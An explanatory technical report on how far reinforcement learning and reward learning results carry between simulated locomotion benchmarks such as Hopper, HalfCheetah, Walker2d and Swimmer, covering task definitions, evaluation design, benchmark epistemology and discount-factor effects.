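# How far reinforcement learning results carry from one benchmark task to another

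## The simulated tasks and what reward learning experiments measure

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Usually someone has to write that reward by hand. Reward learning, a related field, tries to infer it from demonstrations or from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Researchers in both fields test new methods largely on a few simulated robots that run, hop or swim, and they tend to treat a good score on these robots as evidence that a method is good in general.

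That inference fails for the Hopper, a one-legged robot. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, ran the same algorithms on two well-known versions of it, one from OpenAI's Gym and one from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both versions use the MuJoCo physics engine. One of the algorithms, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), learns to predict the simulator and trains largely on its own predictions. On the Gym Hopper, it did at least as well as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the simpler algorithm it builds on. On the DeepMind Hopper, SAC also struggled, but MBPO earned no reward. The comparison used 30 runs with different random seeds, and moderate tuning did not fix MBPO's failure. Which algorithm looks better therefore depends on the version of the Hopper.

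The gap extends beyond one robot. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO and SAC on six Gym tasks and fifteen DeepMind tasks. MBPO matched or beat SAC on all the Gym tasks, but on six of the DeepMind tasks (seven by the count in their later paper) it never improved on the random behaviour it started with. The later paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025), traces much of the failure to the way MBPO trains its predictor. A repaired version beat SAC on five of the seven tasks. The repair did not work on the other two, both of which were Hopper tasks.

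### What a task consists of

Researchers describe a task, or environment, as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts, (S, A, p, r, γ):

- S is the set of states. For the Hopper, a state is the position and velocity of each part of the body.
- A is the set of actions, here the torques at the joints.
- p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. In these benchmarks the physics engine plays this role.
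- r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, a formula that the designers of the task wrote.
- γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which each later reward shrinks once more per step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish:

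G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil set the discount factor γ to 0.99, a common choice, for every algorithm they ran. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. But benchmark scores are usually undiscounted sums, so the agent trains on a slightly different quantity from the one the experimenter reports, even before anyone replaces the benchmark's reward.

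An episode terminates when something happens that the MDP defines as an ending, such as a fall, and is truncated when time runs out. The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Gym's successor Gymnasium, explains in *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* that a time limit lies outside the task and is a practical way to stop an agent from wandering in circles for ever.

The difference enters directly into the arithmetic of learning. Many algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from state s onwards, and after each step they move the estimate towards a target. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct form:

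target = r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′)

Suppose the last reward was 1 and the next state has an estimated value of 80. If the episode ended because the robot fell, there are no future rewards to count and the target is 1. If it ended because of the time limit, the robot could have continued, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2. Code that treats every ending as a termination will teach the agent to assign a very low value to a healthy robot at step 1,000. Gymnasium returns separate signals for the two kinds of ending, as Gym has done since version 0.26. Before that, programs received a single "done" flag and had to look elsewhere to determine which kind of ending had occurred.

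### The benchmark robots

Gymnasium is a software library that gives environments and training algorithms a common interface, so researchers can freely combine them. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents this interoperability as the library's main feature. The library also includes ready-made tasks, among them the five robots below. The entries follow the current documentation (Farama Foundation, *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Swimmer* and *Ant*). "Speed" is forward velocity in metres per second, and "effort" is the sum of the squared actions.

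| Task | Body | Observation (numbers) | Action (numbers) | Reward per step | What ends an episode early | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-v5 | Flat two-legged runner, nine parts | 17 | 6 | speed − 0.1 × effort | Nothing | 1,000 |
| Hopper-v5 | Flat, one leg, four parts | 11 | 3 | 1 if healthy + speed − 0.001 × effort | A fall: torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilted by 0.2 radians or more | 1,000 |
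| Walker2d-v5 | Flat, two legs, seven parts | 17 | 6 | 1 if healthy + speed − 0.001 × effort | A fall: torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilted by 1 radian or more | 1,000 |
| Swimmer-v5 | Chain of three links in a flat pool | 8 | 2 | speed − 0.0001 × effort | Nothing | 1,000 |
| Ant-v5 | Four legs, moves in three dimensions | 105 | 8 | 1 if healthy + speed − 0.5 × effort − contact cost | Torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m | 1,000 |

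Hopper and Ant episodes also end when the simulated state goes out of bounds, which normally means the physics has broken down. All five tasks reward forward movement, so researchers often treat them as interchangeable samples of "locomotion". But they differ in how much reward an agent gets for doing very little. A Hopper that stands still for a whole episode gets about 1,000 points from the health bonus, while a HalfCheetah that lies still gets about zero.

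The tasks have changed between versions, so two papers that both report "Ant" scores may have used noticeably different tasks. Version 4 of Ant left out contact forces by default and so had 27 observations, while the current version has 105. Walker2d's right foot had less friction than its left until version 5 made them equal. In earlier versions, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant received the health bonus at every step, even when they were no longer healthy.

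These robots became standard more through habit than design. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the models to about 2012 and describes them as unrealistic compared with actual robots. They may still be suitable for testing a learning method, but because they are unrealistic, a score on them has little direct value.

The DeepMind Control Suite has similar tasks but different conventions. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, kept the per-step reward for every task in the benchmark set between 0 and 1 and gave the tasks no terminal states. Each episode runs for 1,000 steps, so the total reward always lies between 0 and 1,000, and a reader can interpret it without knowing the task. Every ending is a truncation, meaning that the agent should act as if the episode could have continued. A fallen robot stays in the episode and keeps collecting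 whatever reward its position on the floor earns, often none.

Some tasks with similar names also have different goals. The reward for DeepMind's Cheetah is a tenth of its speed and stops rising at 10 metres per second, while Gym's HalfCheetah has no such cap. DeepMind's Swimmer has 6 or 15 links and must bring its nose to a target, while Gym's has 3 links and must swim to the right.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a stored dataset, with no further access to the simulator. D4RL is the best-known collection of such datasets, and its successor, the Farama Foundation's Minari, hosts many of them alongside newer ones. Each dataset records episodes step by step. In the version of D4RL that TensorFlow distributes, a step of HalfCheetah data contains the 17 observations, the 6 action values, the reward, the discount, and markers for the first step, the last step and a terminal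 state. Because the last step and a terminal state have separate markers, users of the data can distinguish truncation from termination.

The datasets differ mainly in the skill of the policy that produced them. For HalfCheetah, Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo Half Cheetah* lists three: simple, medium and expert. The policy behind *medium v0* trained for 6 million steps and the one behind *expert v0* for 25 million. Both datasets contain 1,000 episodes and a million steps, so every episode has the full 1,000 steps, because the task never ends an episode early. Such datasets are convenient for reward learning experiments because researchers can delete the reward column, try to recover it from the remaining data, and score the result against the original.

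### Two ways to learn a reward

The first way starts from demonstrations. An expert, in these benchmarks usually a policy that has already trained on the true reward, performs the task, and the experimenter records which actions it took in which states. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier D(s, a) then learns to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the policy in training. It does so by minimising

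−[average of log D(s, a) over expert data] − [average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the policy's data].

The policy's reward depends on the classifier's output and is higher for behaviour the classifier classifies as the expert's. Training alternates between updating the policy and retraining the classifier on the policy's new behaviour, until the classifier can distinguish the policy from the expert no better than chance.

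The classifier's output D, its estimated probability that a state and action are the expert's, can be turned into a reward in several ways. When D is 0.8, using natural logarithms, −log(1 − D) is 1.61, log D is −0.22, and log D − log(1 − D) is 1.39. All three rewards rise as the behaviour looks more expert, but −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative. This difference in sign matters on tasks where a fall can end the rewards early.

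What such a reward represents is less obvious than its name suggests. For fixed data, the best possible classifier outputs

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)),

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the frequencies with which the expert and the policy visit that state and action. Substituting this into log D − log(1 − D) gives log(ρ_E / ρ_π). The reward measures how much more often the expert does something than the current policy does it. Once the policy copies the expert perfectly, D is one half everywhere and this reward is zero everywhere, so the final classifier holds no description of the task at all. The method can produce an excellent imitator and leave behind no usable reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) tries to avoid this outcome. It builds the classifier as D = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)), and the researcher keeps the function f as the learned reward.

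Preference-based reward learning asks for less from the human side. A judge sees two short stretches of behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. The standard model of that choice comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. If R(A) is the sum of the learned rewards over stretch A, and R(B) the sum over B, then

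P(judge prefers A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Suppose the learned reward gives the three steps of A the values 1.0, 0.5 and 1.5, and the three steps of B the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The sums are 3 and 2, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is e³ / (e³ + e²) = 20.1 / 27.5, or about 73%. Training adjusts the reward to make the judge's actual choices more probable. The penalty for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability predicted for the judge's choice. It is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if B, so an unexpected choice changes the reward more than an expected one.

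The formula uses only the difference between the two sums, so adding 10 to the reward of every step changes the sums to 33 and 32 but leaves the prediction at 73%. Comparisons between stretches of equal length therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point. This hardly matters on HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same number of steps and a constant adds the same amount to every policy's return. On a task where a fall ends the episode, the same constant can determine whether staying upright earns a higher return than falling. The judge's consistency does provide information about the reward's scale, because doubling all the rewards would raise the prediction from 73% to 88%.

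In benchmark studies, the judge is often a short program that adds up the true reward over each stretch and picks the one with the higher total. This makes thousands of comparisons easy to run and repeat. The answers also follow the true reward exactly, without the hesitation, inconsistency and error of a human judge.

### The usual experiment

With either method, a typical experiment follows the same steps. The researcher takes a task that already has a reward, such as Walker2d, and hides this true reward from the learning method. The true reward is used only to train the expert that gives the demonstrations, or to answer the comparisons. The method learns a reward from these data, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as SAC trains a policy on it. The researcher then runs the finished policy and adds up the true reward it collects.

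Raw totals from different tasks are hard to compare, so papers often rescale them:

normalised score = (policy's return − random policy's return) / (reference policy's return − random policy's return)

If a random policy earns 20, the expert 3,500 and the new policy 2,800, the new policy's normalised score is 2,780 / 3,480, or 0.80. The reference policy, which scores 1, is commonly the expert or a policy trained directly on the true reward. Some papers multiply the score by 100.

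The design takes few resources, anyone can repeat it, and it measures whether the robot ends up doing the task, which users of reward learning care about. But the final score measures the policy. The learned reward affects that score only through a training run, which also depends on the training algorithm and the task.

A low score can come from the algorithm rather than the learned reward. MBPO scored low on DeepMind's Hopper even though it trained on the true reward. Had someone used MBPO on that task to evaluate a learned reward, the policy would very probably have scored close to zero however good the reward was. To attribute a low score to the learned reward, an experimenter needs to show at least that the same algorithm succeeds on the same task when it trains on the true reward.

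A high score can also overstate how well the learned reward captures the goal. A policy visits only a small part of the possible states, and the reward needs only to push it in a useful direction in those states. The reward can therefore be badly wrong about behaviour the policy never tries without lowering the score. The rules of some tasks also help the policy learn. If an episode ends when the agent falls, for example, any steady positive reward favours staying upright. A reward that contains no information about walking may then still produce a respectable score, and the usual experiment cannot distinguish it from a reward that captured the goal.

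### Two meanings of "it generalises"

People who say that a reinforcement learning result generalises may mean that a trained policy still works under new conditions. For example, a controller that learned to walk on one simulated floor might still walk when the floor is slippery, or when the robot is a real one. They may instead mean that a method, or a conclusion about it, carries over to other tasks. For example, if algorithm X beat algorithm Y on the Gym Hopper, X might also beat Y on another task when both start training from scratch there. This report is about the second meaning.

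Voelcker and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. They tested whether the same algorithm could produce a competent policy on each Hopper. They did not move a policy from one to the other, which could not have worked without modification because one robot takes three torques and the other four. They contrast a benchmark with the simulator an engineer might use to build a controller for one particular robot. The engineer wants that controller and can tune everything to get it. A researcher using a benchmark doesn't need the controller, but wants to learn about the method and uses the task as a stand-in for problems that are harder to specify. They conclude that, at a minimum, an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well on other environments with similar objectives.

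One could object that the requirement is too strict, because the two Hoppers differ in their bodies, observations and rewards, and no algorithm is best on every problem. Voelcker and colleagues grant that differing results are not surprising in themselves, but they argue that such details should not matter this much when the robot and the goal are nominally the same. The objection is strongest against sweeping claims, including negative ones. For example, TD-MPC2 learns a model of the simulator, as MBPO does, and performs strongly on the DeepMind Hopper, so MBPO's failure there does not show that all such algorithms would fail.

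## Deciding what an experiment is meant to show

MBPO's failure on DeepMind's Hopper refutes the claim that MBPO always does at least as well as SAC on hopping robots, but it is far from enough to show that SAC is the better algorithm for simulated robots in general. The further tasks an experimenter needs, if any, depend on the claim being tested.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts a procedure from psychological testing for working out what conclusion an experiment can support. The researcher writes down the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which the scores would support it, collects evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. The paper discusses benchmarks for prediction, such as image classification, but the procedure carries over to reinforcement learning. The paper also separates three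 inferences that people tend to make all at once. For the Hopper, generalisation goes from the observed runs to new runs on the same Hopper, and is the only one of the three that more random seeds help with. Extrapolation goes to other benchmark tasks, and conceptualisation goes to an idea such as "locomotion".

### Four kinds of claim

Abstracts often contain a sentence such as "our method learns better rewards", which doesn't specify the rival method, the tasks, or what "better" means. Suppose the rival is AIRL, and "better" means that a policy trained on the learned reward earns a higher true return. The sentence could still mean any of four things.

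| Kind of claim | The sentence rewritten | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "From 20 demonstrations on Walker2d-v5, our method learned a reward that trained a policy to 80% of the expert's true return." | One |
| Refutation | "AIRL does not always learn the best reward: on Walker2d-v5, a policy trained on ours earned a higher true return." | One counterexample |
| Comparison | "Across simulated walking robots whose episodes end at a fall, policies trained on our rewards earn a higher true return on average than policies trained on AIRL's." | A sample of that class |
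| Mechanism | "Our rewards work better because our method fixes the reward's zero point, which matters only when episodes can end early." | Matched versions of a task, with early endings and without |

A capability claim is about what is possible, so one task can establish it, given enough runs to rule out a fluke.

One task is enough to refute a claim that something always holds, but not a claim that it usually holds. The task must also be a fair test. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's repair reversed most of MBPO's failures on the DeepMind tasks, so those failures are evidence only against MBPO as published.

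Readers will usually take the original sentence as a comparison, which is the hardest of the four to support. Researchers who make that comparison have to say which class of tasks they mean and test on tasks from that class that they did not pick for their results.

A claim about mechanism can need fewer tasks but more control over them. For example, to test whether early termination explained the gap between the two Hoppers, Voelcker and colleagues added a third version, the Gym robot with termination switched off. MBPO struggled on it, but SAC and Aligned Latent Models (ALM), which learns a model of the task like MBPO, both earned about as much as before. ALM had earned nothing on DeepMind's Hopper, so the lack of termination cannot by itself explain that failure.

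Voelcker and colleagues' experiment with Diversity is All You Need (DIAYN) is less conclusive. DIAYN ignores the task's reward and trains the agent to behave in ways that a classifier can tell apart. "Diversity is All You Need" reported a variety of dynamic movements on a Hopper with early termination, but Voelcker and colleagues got static poses on DeepMind's Hopper, which has no early termination. They attributed the static poses to this difference, which is plausible because a robot that is allowed to lie on the floor can easily find poses that look different. But DeepMind's Hopper also has an extra joint, so the two setups differ in more than termination.

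### Ranking algorithms or explaining them

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argue that the field relies too heavily on ranking methods. They surveyed 144 non-theory reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022. They found that 131 compared the performance of methods on benchmark tasks, while only 51 included an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works. They call such experiments scientific testing and want them to become the main form of evidence.

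Part of their argument concerns how many runs a reliable comparison needs. They ran eight standard algorithms on fourteen small, classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each pairing, and treated the results as the true values. They then drew much smaller sets of runs from this pool and checked how often the usual 95% confidence intervals missed those values. They advise against relying on such intervals with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm on each task, though highly cited papers have used one, three or five. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more if the tasks are weighted so that no algorithm can win through a lucky choice of weights.

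These figures depend on how close the algorithms are in performance. Jordan and colleagues accept that an algorithm that dominates on every task is easy to identify, and it should not take hundreds of runs to show that an algorithm earning no reward is worse than its competitor. The argument about the number of runs needed applies mainly to small differences, which many claims of improvement rest on.

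They also argue that a ranking shows which algorithm did best but not why, which would be true even with unlimited computing power. Their example is exploration, the problem of getting an agent to try actions whose value it does not yet know. The task is a grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 placed ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 placed seventeen steps away. One method gives the agent a novelty bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of times it has taken that action in that state. With β = 5, the bonus is 5 after one try, as much as the nearer reward, and 0.5 after 100 tries. A competing method restarts episodes from states the agent has seldom visited.

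Jordan and colleagues varied β and measured where the agent went. When β was too low, the agent got stuck going to the nearer goal. At β = 5, it practically ignored both goals until the bonus had faded. They also varied how often the grid moved the agent at random, which changes its chance of reaching the far room by accident. With the restarting method, the agent spent more time in that room at every setting they tried. An ordinary benchmark would have compared the two methods at one value of β, and the winner might have depended on that value.

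A finding about a small grid may not hold for a robot controlled by a neural network. Jordan and colleagues chose the grid to exclude other causes, and they still want benchmarks used afterwards as "sanity or scaling checks" on ideas that controlled experiments have already supported. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, likewise puts understanding ahead of performance. Under either proposal, researchers still have to check whether a mechanism found in one task also occurs in others.

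### The case for shared benchmarks

If every group invented its own tasks, each would have to rerun everyone else's methods to compare results. Missing data, poorly documented code, changing software and limited computing budgets make this hard, according to *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), which offers a shared collection of past runs as a remedy. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes unusually fast progress in data-driven research to shared data, shared code and common challenge problems. Speech recognition and machine translation went through this change after the 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored common tasks scored by a referee. Researchers who had updated their results twice a year could now test an idea every hour, as Raji, Bender and colleagues recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021).

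Shared tasks also make it harder for researchers to choose tests that suit their own method, whether or not they mean to. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends Atari games partly because an independent party made them, leaving them "free of experimenter's bias". *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) makes a similar case for common tasks in which impartial outsiders prepare the data and keep part of it secret for the final test.

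The simulated robot tasks give less protection than this. None are held back, so researchers can tune a method on the same tasks they report, and they still choose which tasks to report. The papers that introduced the four algorithms Voelcker and colleagues tested all reported results on the Gym version of Hopper. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes the general problem that a method can look superior for reasons other than its merit.

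Image classification provides the best evidence that a ranking can carry over. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers competed for years. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when a later team rebuilt its test set by the same procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. The main models of the period, trained on it from scratch, again came out in the same order. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* concludes that benchmarks are useful more for their rankings than for their scores. It also warns that this stability breaks down for language model benchmarks that merge many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models.

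Researchers can't assume that reinforcement learning rankings carry over to other tasks as ImageNet rankings have, because they changed between two versions of one robot. Shared tasks still make results comparable and easy to obtain, but researchers have to test whether a ranking holds for their own tasks.

Raji and colleagues object to a larger inference, from performance on a benchmark to a general ability. They describe the problem as one of construct validity, which is how well the data and the metric represent what a researcher claims to measure. One of their cases is GLUE, a set of English language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. The makers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them by practical criteria such as licensing and format. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". They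 think adding more tasks would not help, because no theory of the ability guided the choice of tasks. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and studying broader questions with other methods, such as error analysis and removing a system's components one by one.

They concentrate on datasets and mention game-playing only briefly, but reinforcement learning has also moved from specific benchmarks to claims about general ability. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced their suite of Atari games as a way to evaluate "general, domain-independent AI technology", and reported results on more than 55 games. Those results are about Atari games, and adding a few more games would not change that. A specific benchmark can still be informative about other tasks, as ImageNet shows, but someone has to name the wider class of tasks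 and check that the results carry over to it.

### A sample from which population?

A comparison across a class of tasks needs a sample of those tasks, but reinforcement learning has no agreed population to draw one from. The set of all MDPs is too broad, because probably no single algorithm can be efficient on all of them, and "real problems" is too vague. Voelcker and colleagues point out that the field has not even agreed on what the Hopper tasks represent. Statistical methods that treat benchmark tasks as random draws therefore assume a population that nobody has described.

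Authors can reply by naming a narrower class of tasks. Voelcker and colleagues want them to define it by properties that anyone can measure, rather than by intuitive labels such as "legged robot". One of their examples is the effective horizon, which Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) define in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. It is roughly the number of steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively if it evaluates everything after that by acting at random.

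The definition uses a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). Take a deterministic task with A possible actions and episodes of T steps. At each step, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, completes the episode with random actions, and repeats this m times per sequence. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. Over a whole task this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience. Let m_k be the smallest m with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time, or infinity if no m is enough. Then

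H = the minimum over k of (k + log_A m_k),

and the experience GORP needs, with the best choice of k, is T² × A^H.

Suppose there are four actions and 50 steps. If looking one step ahead takes 64 random completions per sequence, the value is 1 + log₄ 64 = 4. If looking two steps ahead takes 4 completions per sequence, the value is 2 + log₄ 4 = 3. If no other lookahead depth gives a lower value, the effective horizon is 3 and GORP needs 50² × 4³ = 160,000 steps.

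H is about as long as the episode when only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, and small when every correct action earns one. It stays small even if the task gives all those rewards at the end, because the random completions still receive them.

Laidlaw and colleagues computed H for 155 deterministic tasks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen game suite and 33 small grid worlds. They then trained two widely used algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Deep Q-Network (DQN), on each task. Among the tasks an algorithm solved, the rank correlation between the experience predicted from H and the experience needed was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. For comparison, the correlation between the experience PPO needed and the experience DQN needed was 0.77. H was worse at predicting the effect of deliberately changing a task. Across 77 versions of the grid worlds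 with extra guiding rewards, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), extends the idea to tasks with random transitions. Its GORP-like algorithm succeeded on 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and on none that both failed.

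For the simulated robots, though, the effective horizon is only an example of what a useful property might look like. Both versions assume a finite list of actions, while a Hopper's torques vary continuously, and calculating H exactly requires a complete table of the task's states. Such tables also leave out what the agent sees. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) found that the same underlying task can be much harder or easier depending on whether the agent receives a short list of numbers or an image. They also found that measures computed from the table predict performance poorly on their own.

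Difficulty measures that work with continuous actions have problems too. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested two that estimate difficulty from the returns of untrained, random policies. They used simulated arm-reaching tasks whose order of difficulty is known. One measure wrongly rated a two-joint arm as easier than a one-joint arm. The other wrongly rated a task that rewards only success as easier than one that also rewards getting closer to the target.

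Researchers who work with the robots can still group tasks by plainer properties found in the task definitions, such as whether a fall ends the episode, whether standing still earns points, and how many joints the agent controls. For example, a reader can check which tasks have a two-dimensional robot that earns a bonus for staying healthy and an episode that ends at a fall. This class includes Gym's Hopper and Walker2d but not HalfCheetah. Experiments can then test whether the class is useful. If one method wins on Hopper and loses on Walker2d, the description has left out something that affects the result.

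## Why results differ between HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer

HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer all reward a robot for moving forward, but the best algorithm on one of them can be the worst on another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran four algorithms that were standard at the time: Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), Actor Critic using Kronecker-Factored Trust Region (ACKTR), PPO and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). They trained each algorithm with its default settings on every task, using five random seeds. The table gives the mean return, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

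| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-v1 | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) |
| Hopper-v1 | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) |
| Walker2d-v1 | 1,582 (901 to 2,174) | 2,285 (1,246 to 3,235) | 2,926 (2,514 to 3,361) | 3,072 (2,957 to 3,183) |
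| Swimmer-v1 | 31 (21 to 46) | 50 (42 to 55) | 107 (101 to 118) | 214 (141 to 287) |

DDPG ranks first on HalfCheetah, followed by ACKTR, PPO and TRPO. The order is reversed on Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. Kendall's tau, which measures the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, is therefore −1 between HalfCheetah and any other task, and 1 between any two of the other three.

The middle of these rankings is uncertain because many of the intervals overlap. On Walker2d, for example, ACKTR's mean is 44% higher than DDPG's, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The reversal between DDPG and TRPO is much clearer, since their intervals do not overlap on any task. DDPG's return is four times TRPO's on HalfCheetah, but TRPO's is nearly twice DDPG's on Walker2d, so two papers that each used only one of these tasks would have reported opposite rankings.

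TRPO scores highest on three of the four tasks but has the lowest average raw score, 1,876, because the algorithms differ by thousands of points on HalfCheetah and by less than 200 on Swimmer.

Henderson and colleagues attribute DDPG's results to the stability of the tasks. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions. HalfCheetah is stable, so a bad action does little harm. Hopper falls over easily, so many exploratory actions end in sudden failure, and DDPG has trouble learning which actions have a high value. This explanation fits the learning curves, but the experiment did not test it separately. HalfCheetah and Hopper differ in their bodies, rewards and rules for ending an episode, any of which could contribute.

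### What a fall costs

Hopper is unstable in two ways: its body tips over easily, and the task ends the episode when it does. The second of these is enough to make standing still attractive. Suppose a beginner earns 1 point per step for staying healthy and 1 more for moving at 1 metre per second, and falls with probability p at each step. If we ignore the time limit and the small penalty for effort, its expected discounted return is

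G = 2 / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

Each step multiplies the expected reward by γ and by 1 − p, the chance that the robot stays upright. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of falling per step, G is 100.5. A robot that stands still and never falls gets 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so moving is barely better. At a 2% chance of falling, G drops to 67 and standing still is clearly better.

A HalfCheetah that averages the same speed also gets a discounted return of about 100, however often it stumbles, while one that lies still gets zero, so even clumsy movement is worth learning. On Hopper, an algorithm that adds noise to its actions raises the chance of falling, so moving appears less rewarding than it would without the noise. Henderson and colleagues saw DDPG learn only to survive on Hopper.

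A robot with a 1% chance of falling at each step soon falls, because the steps are short. A step lasts 0.008 seconds in Hopper and Walker2d, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, so the robot in the example would fall after 0.8 seconds on average. A step of HalfCheetah lasts 0.05 seconds, so a full episode covers 50 seconds of simulated time, compared with 8 seconds for Hopper. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both, a reward loses half its value after 69 steps, which is 3.4 seconds for HalfCheetah and about half a second for Hopper.

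Early termination can help exploration too. After each fall the robot starts again upright, so the agent spends little of its training on the floor. A HalfCheetah that flips onto its back may stay there for the rest of the episode, and all those steps go into its training data. Whether early termination makes a task easier therefore depends on the algorithm and on how easily the robot can recover. In reward learning, early termination can also reveal part of the hidden reward.

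### Differences within one task

Results also vary a great deal within HalfCheetah. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on it ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them gave p = 0.0016. Five seeds can therefore mislead, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do, because the paper shows only one of the 126 ways to split the runs.

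Differences between tasks also depend on the code. Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of TRPO, each with the same small neural network. The implementations had mean scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, and 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 on Hopper. The third implementation had the highest mean on Hopper but the lowest on HalfCheetah. Changing its activation function, the formula that each unit of the network applies to its input, raised its HalfCheetah score from 205 to 1,045 but its Hopper score only from 2,828 to 2,941.

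A change in settings can sharply lower scores on Hopper as well as on HalfCheetah. When Henderson and colleagues gave PPO a larger policy network and left its other settings alone, its score fell from 2,790 to 61 on Hopper and from 2,201 to −1,180 on HalfCheetah. They suggest that the larger network needed different settings. A report that TRPO or PPO did badly on a task may therefore apply only to one implementation with one set of defaults.

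### Swimmer and the discount factor

Stability can't be the whole explanation, because DDPG did well on HalfCheetah but came last on Swimmer, where exploration can't lead to a fall.

Franceschetti, Lacoux and colleagues (2022), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Work on Swimmer*, found a different cause. They set out to explain why deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, barely reached 100 points on Swimmer in most papers and often got stuck around 40, while direct policy search easily passed 300. Direct policy search methods, which include evolutionary algorithms, try many variations of a policy, run each for a whole episode, and keep those with the highest total reward. The best published score was 362. Henderson and colleagues' TRPO scored 214, better than most deep reinforcement learning but still well below 300. The Farama Foundation sets the reward threshold for the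 current Swimmer at 360.

Franceschetti and colleagues examined how the robots moved and found that the best policies swam like a snake. Others threw the tail forward for a burst of speed at the start and then got stuck. Another group bent the body into a U shape and stopped. Both reached a higher peak speed in the first steps than the snake-like policies, but moved much more slowly afterwards.

Training uses a discounted sum of rewards, while the score is the plain sum, and this mismatch has a large effect on Swimmer. At γ = 0.99, the last reward in a 1,000-step episode is multiplied by about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.00004. Direct policy search doesn't have this mismatch because it uses the plain sum.

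An invented example shows the size of the effect. Policy A lunges forward and earns 2 points per step for 50 steps, then nothing. Policy B swims steadily and earns 0.3 points per step for all 1,000 steps. With discount factor γ, a policy that earns r per step for n steps has a discounted return of r(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ).

| Discount factor | A: lunge, then stop | B: swim steadily | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
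| 0.99 | 79 | 30 | A |
| 0.997 | 93 | 95 | B, narrowly |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 286 | B |
| 1 (the benchmark score) | 100 | 300 | B |

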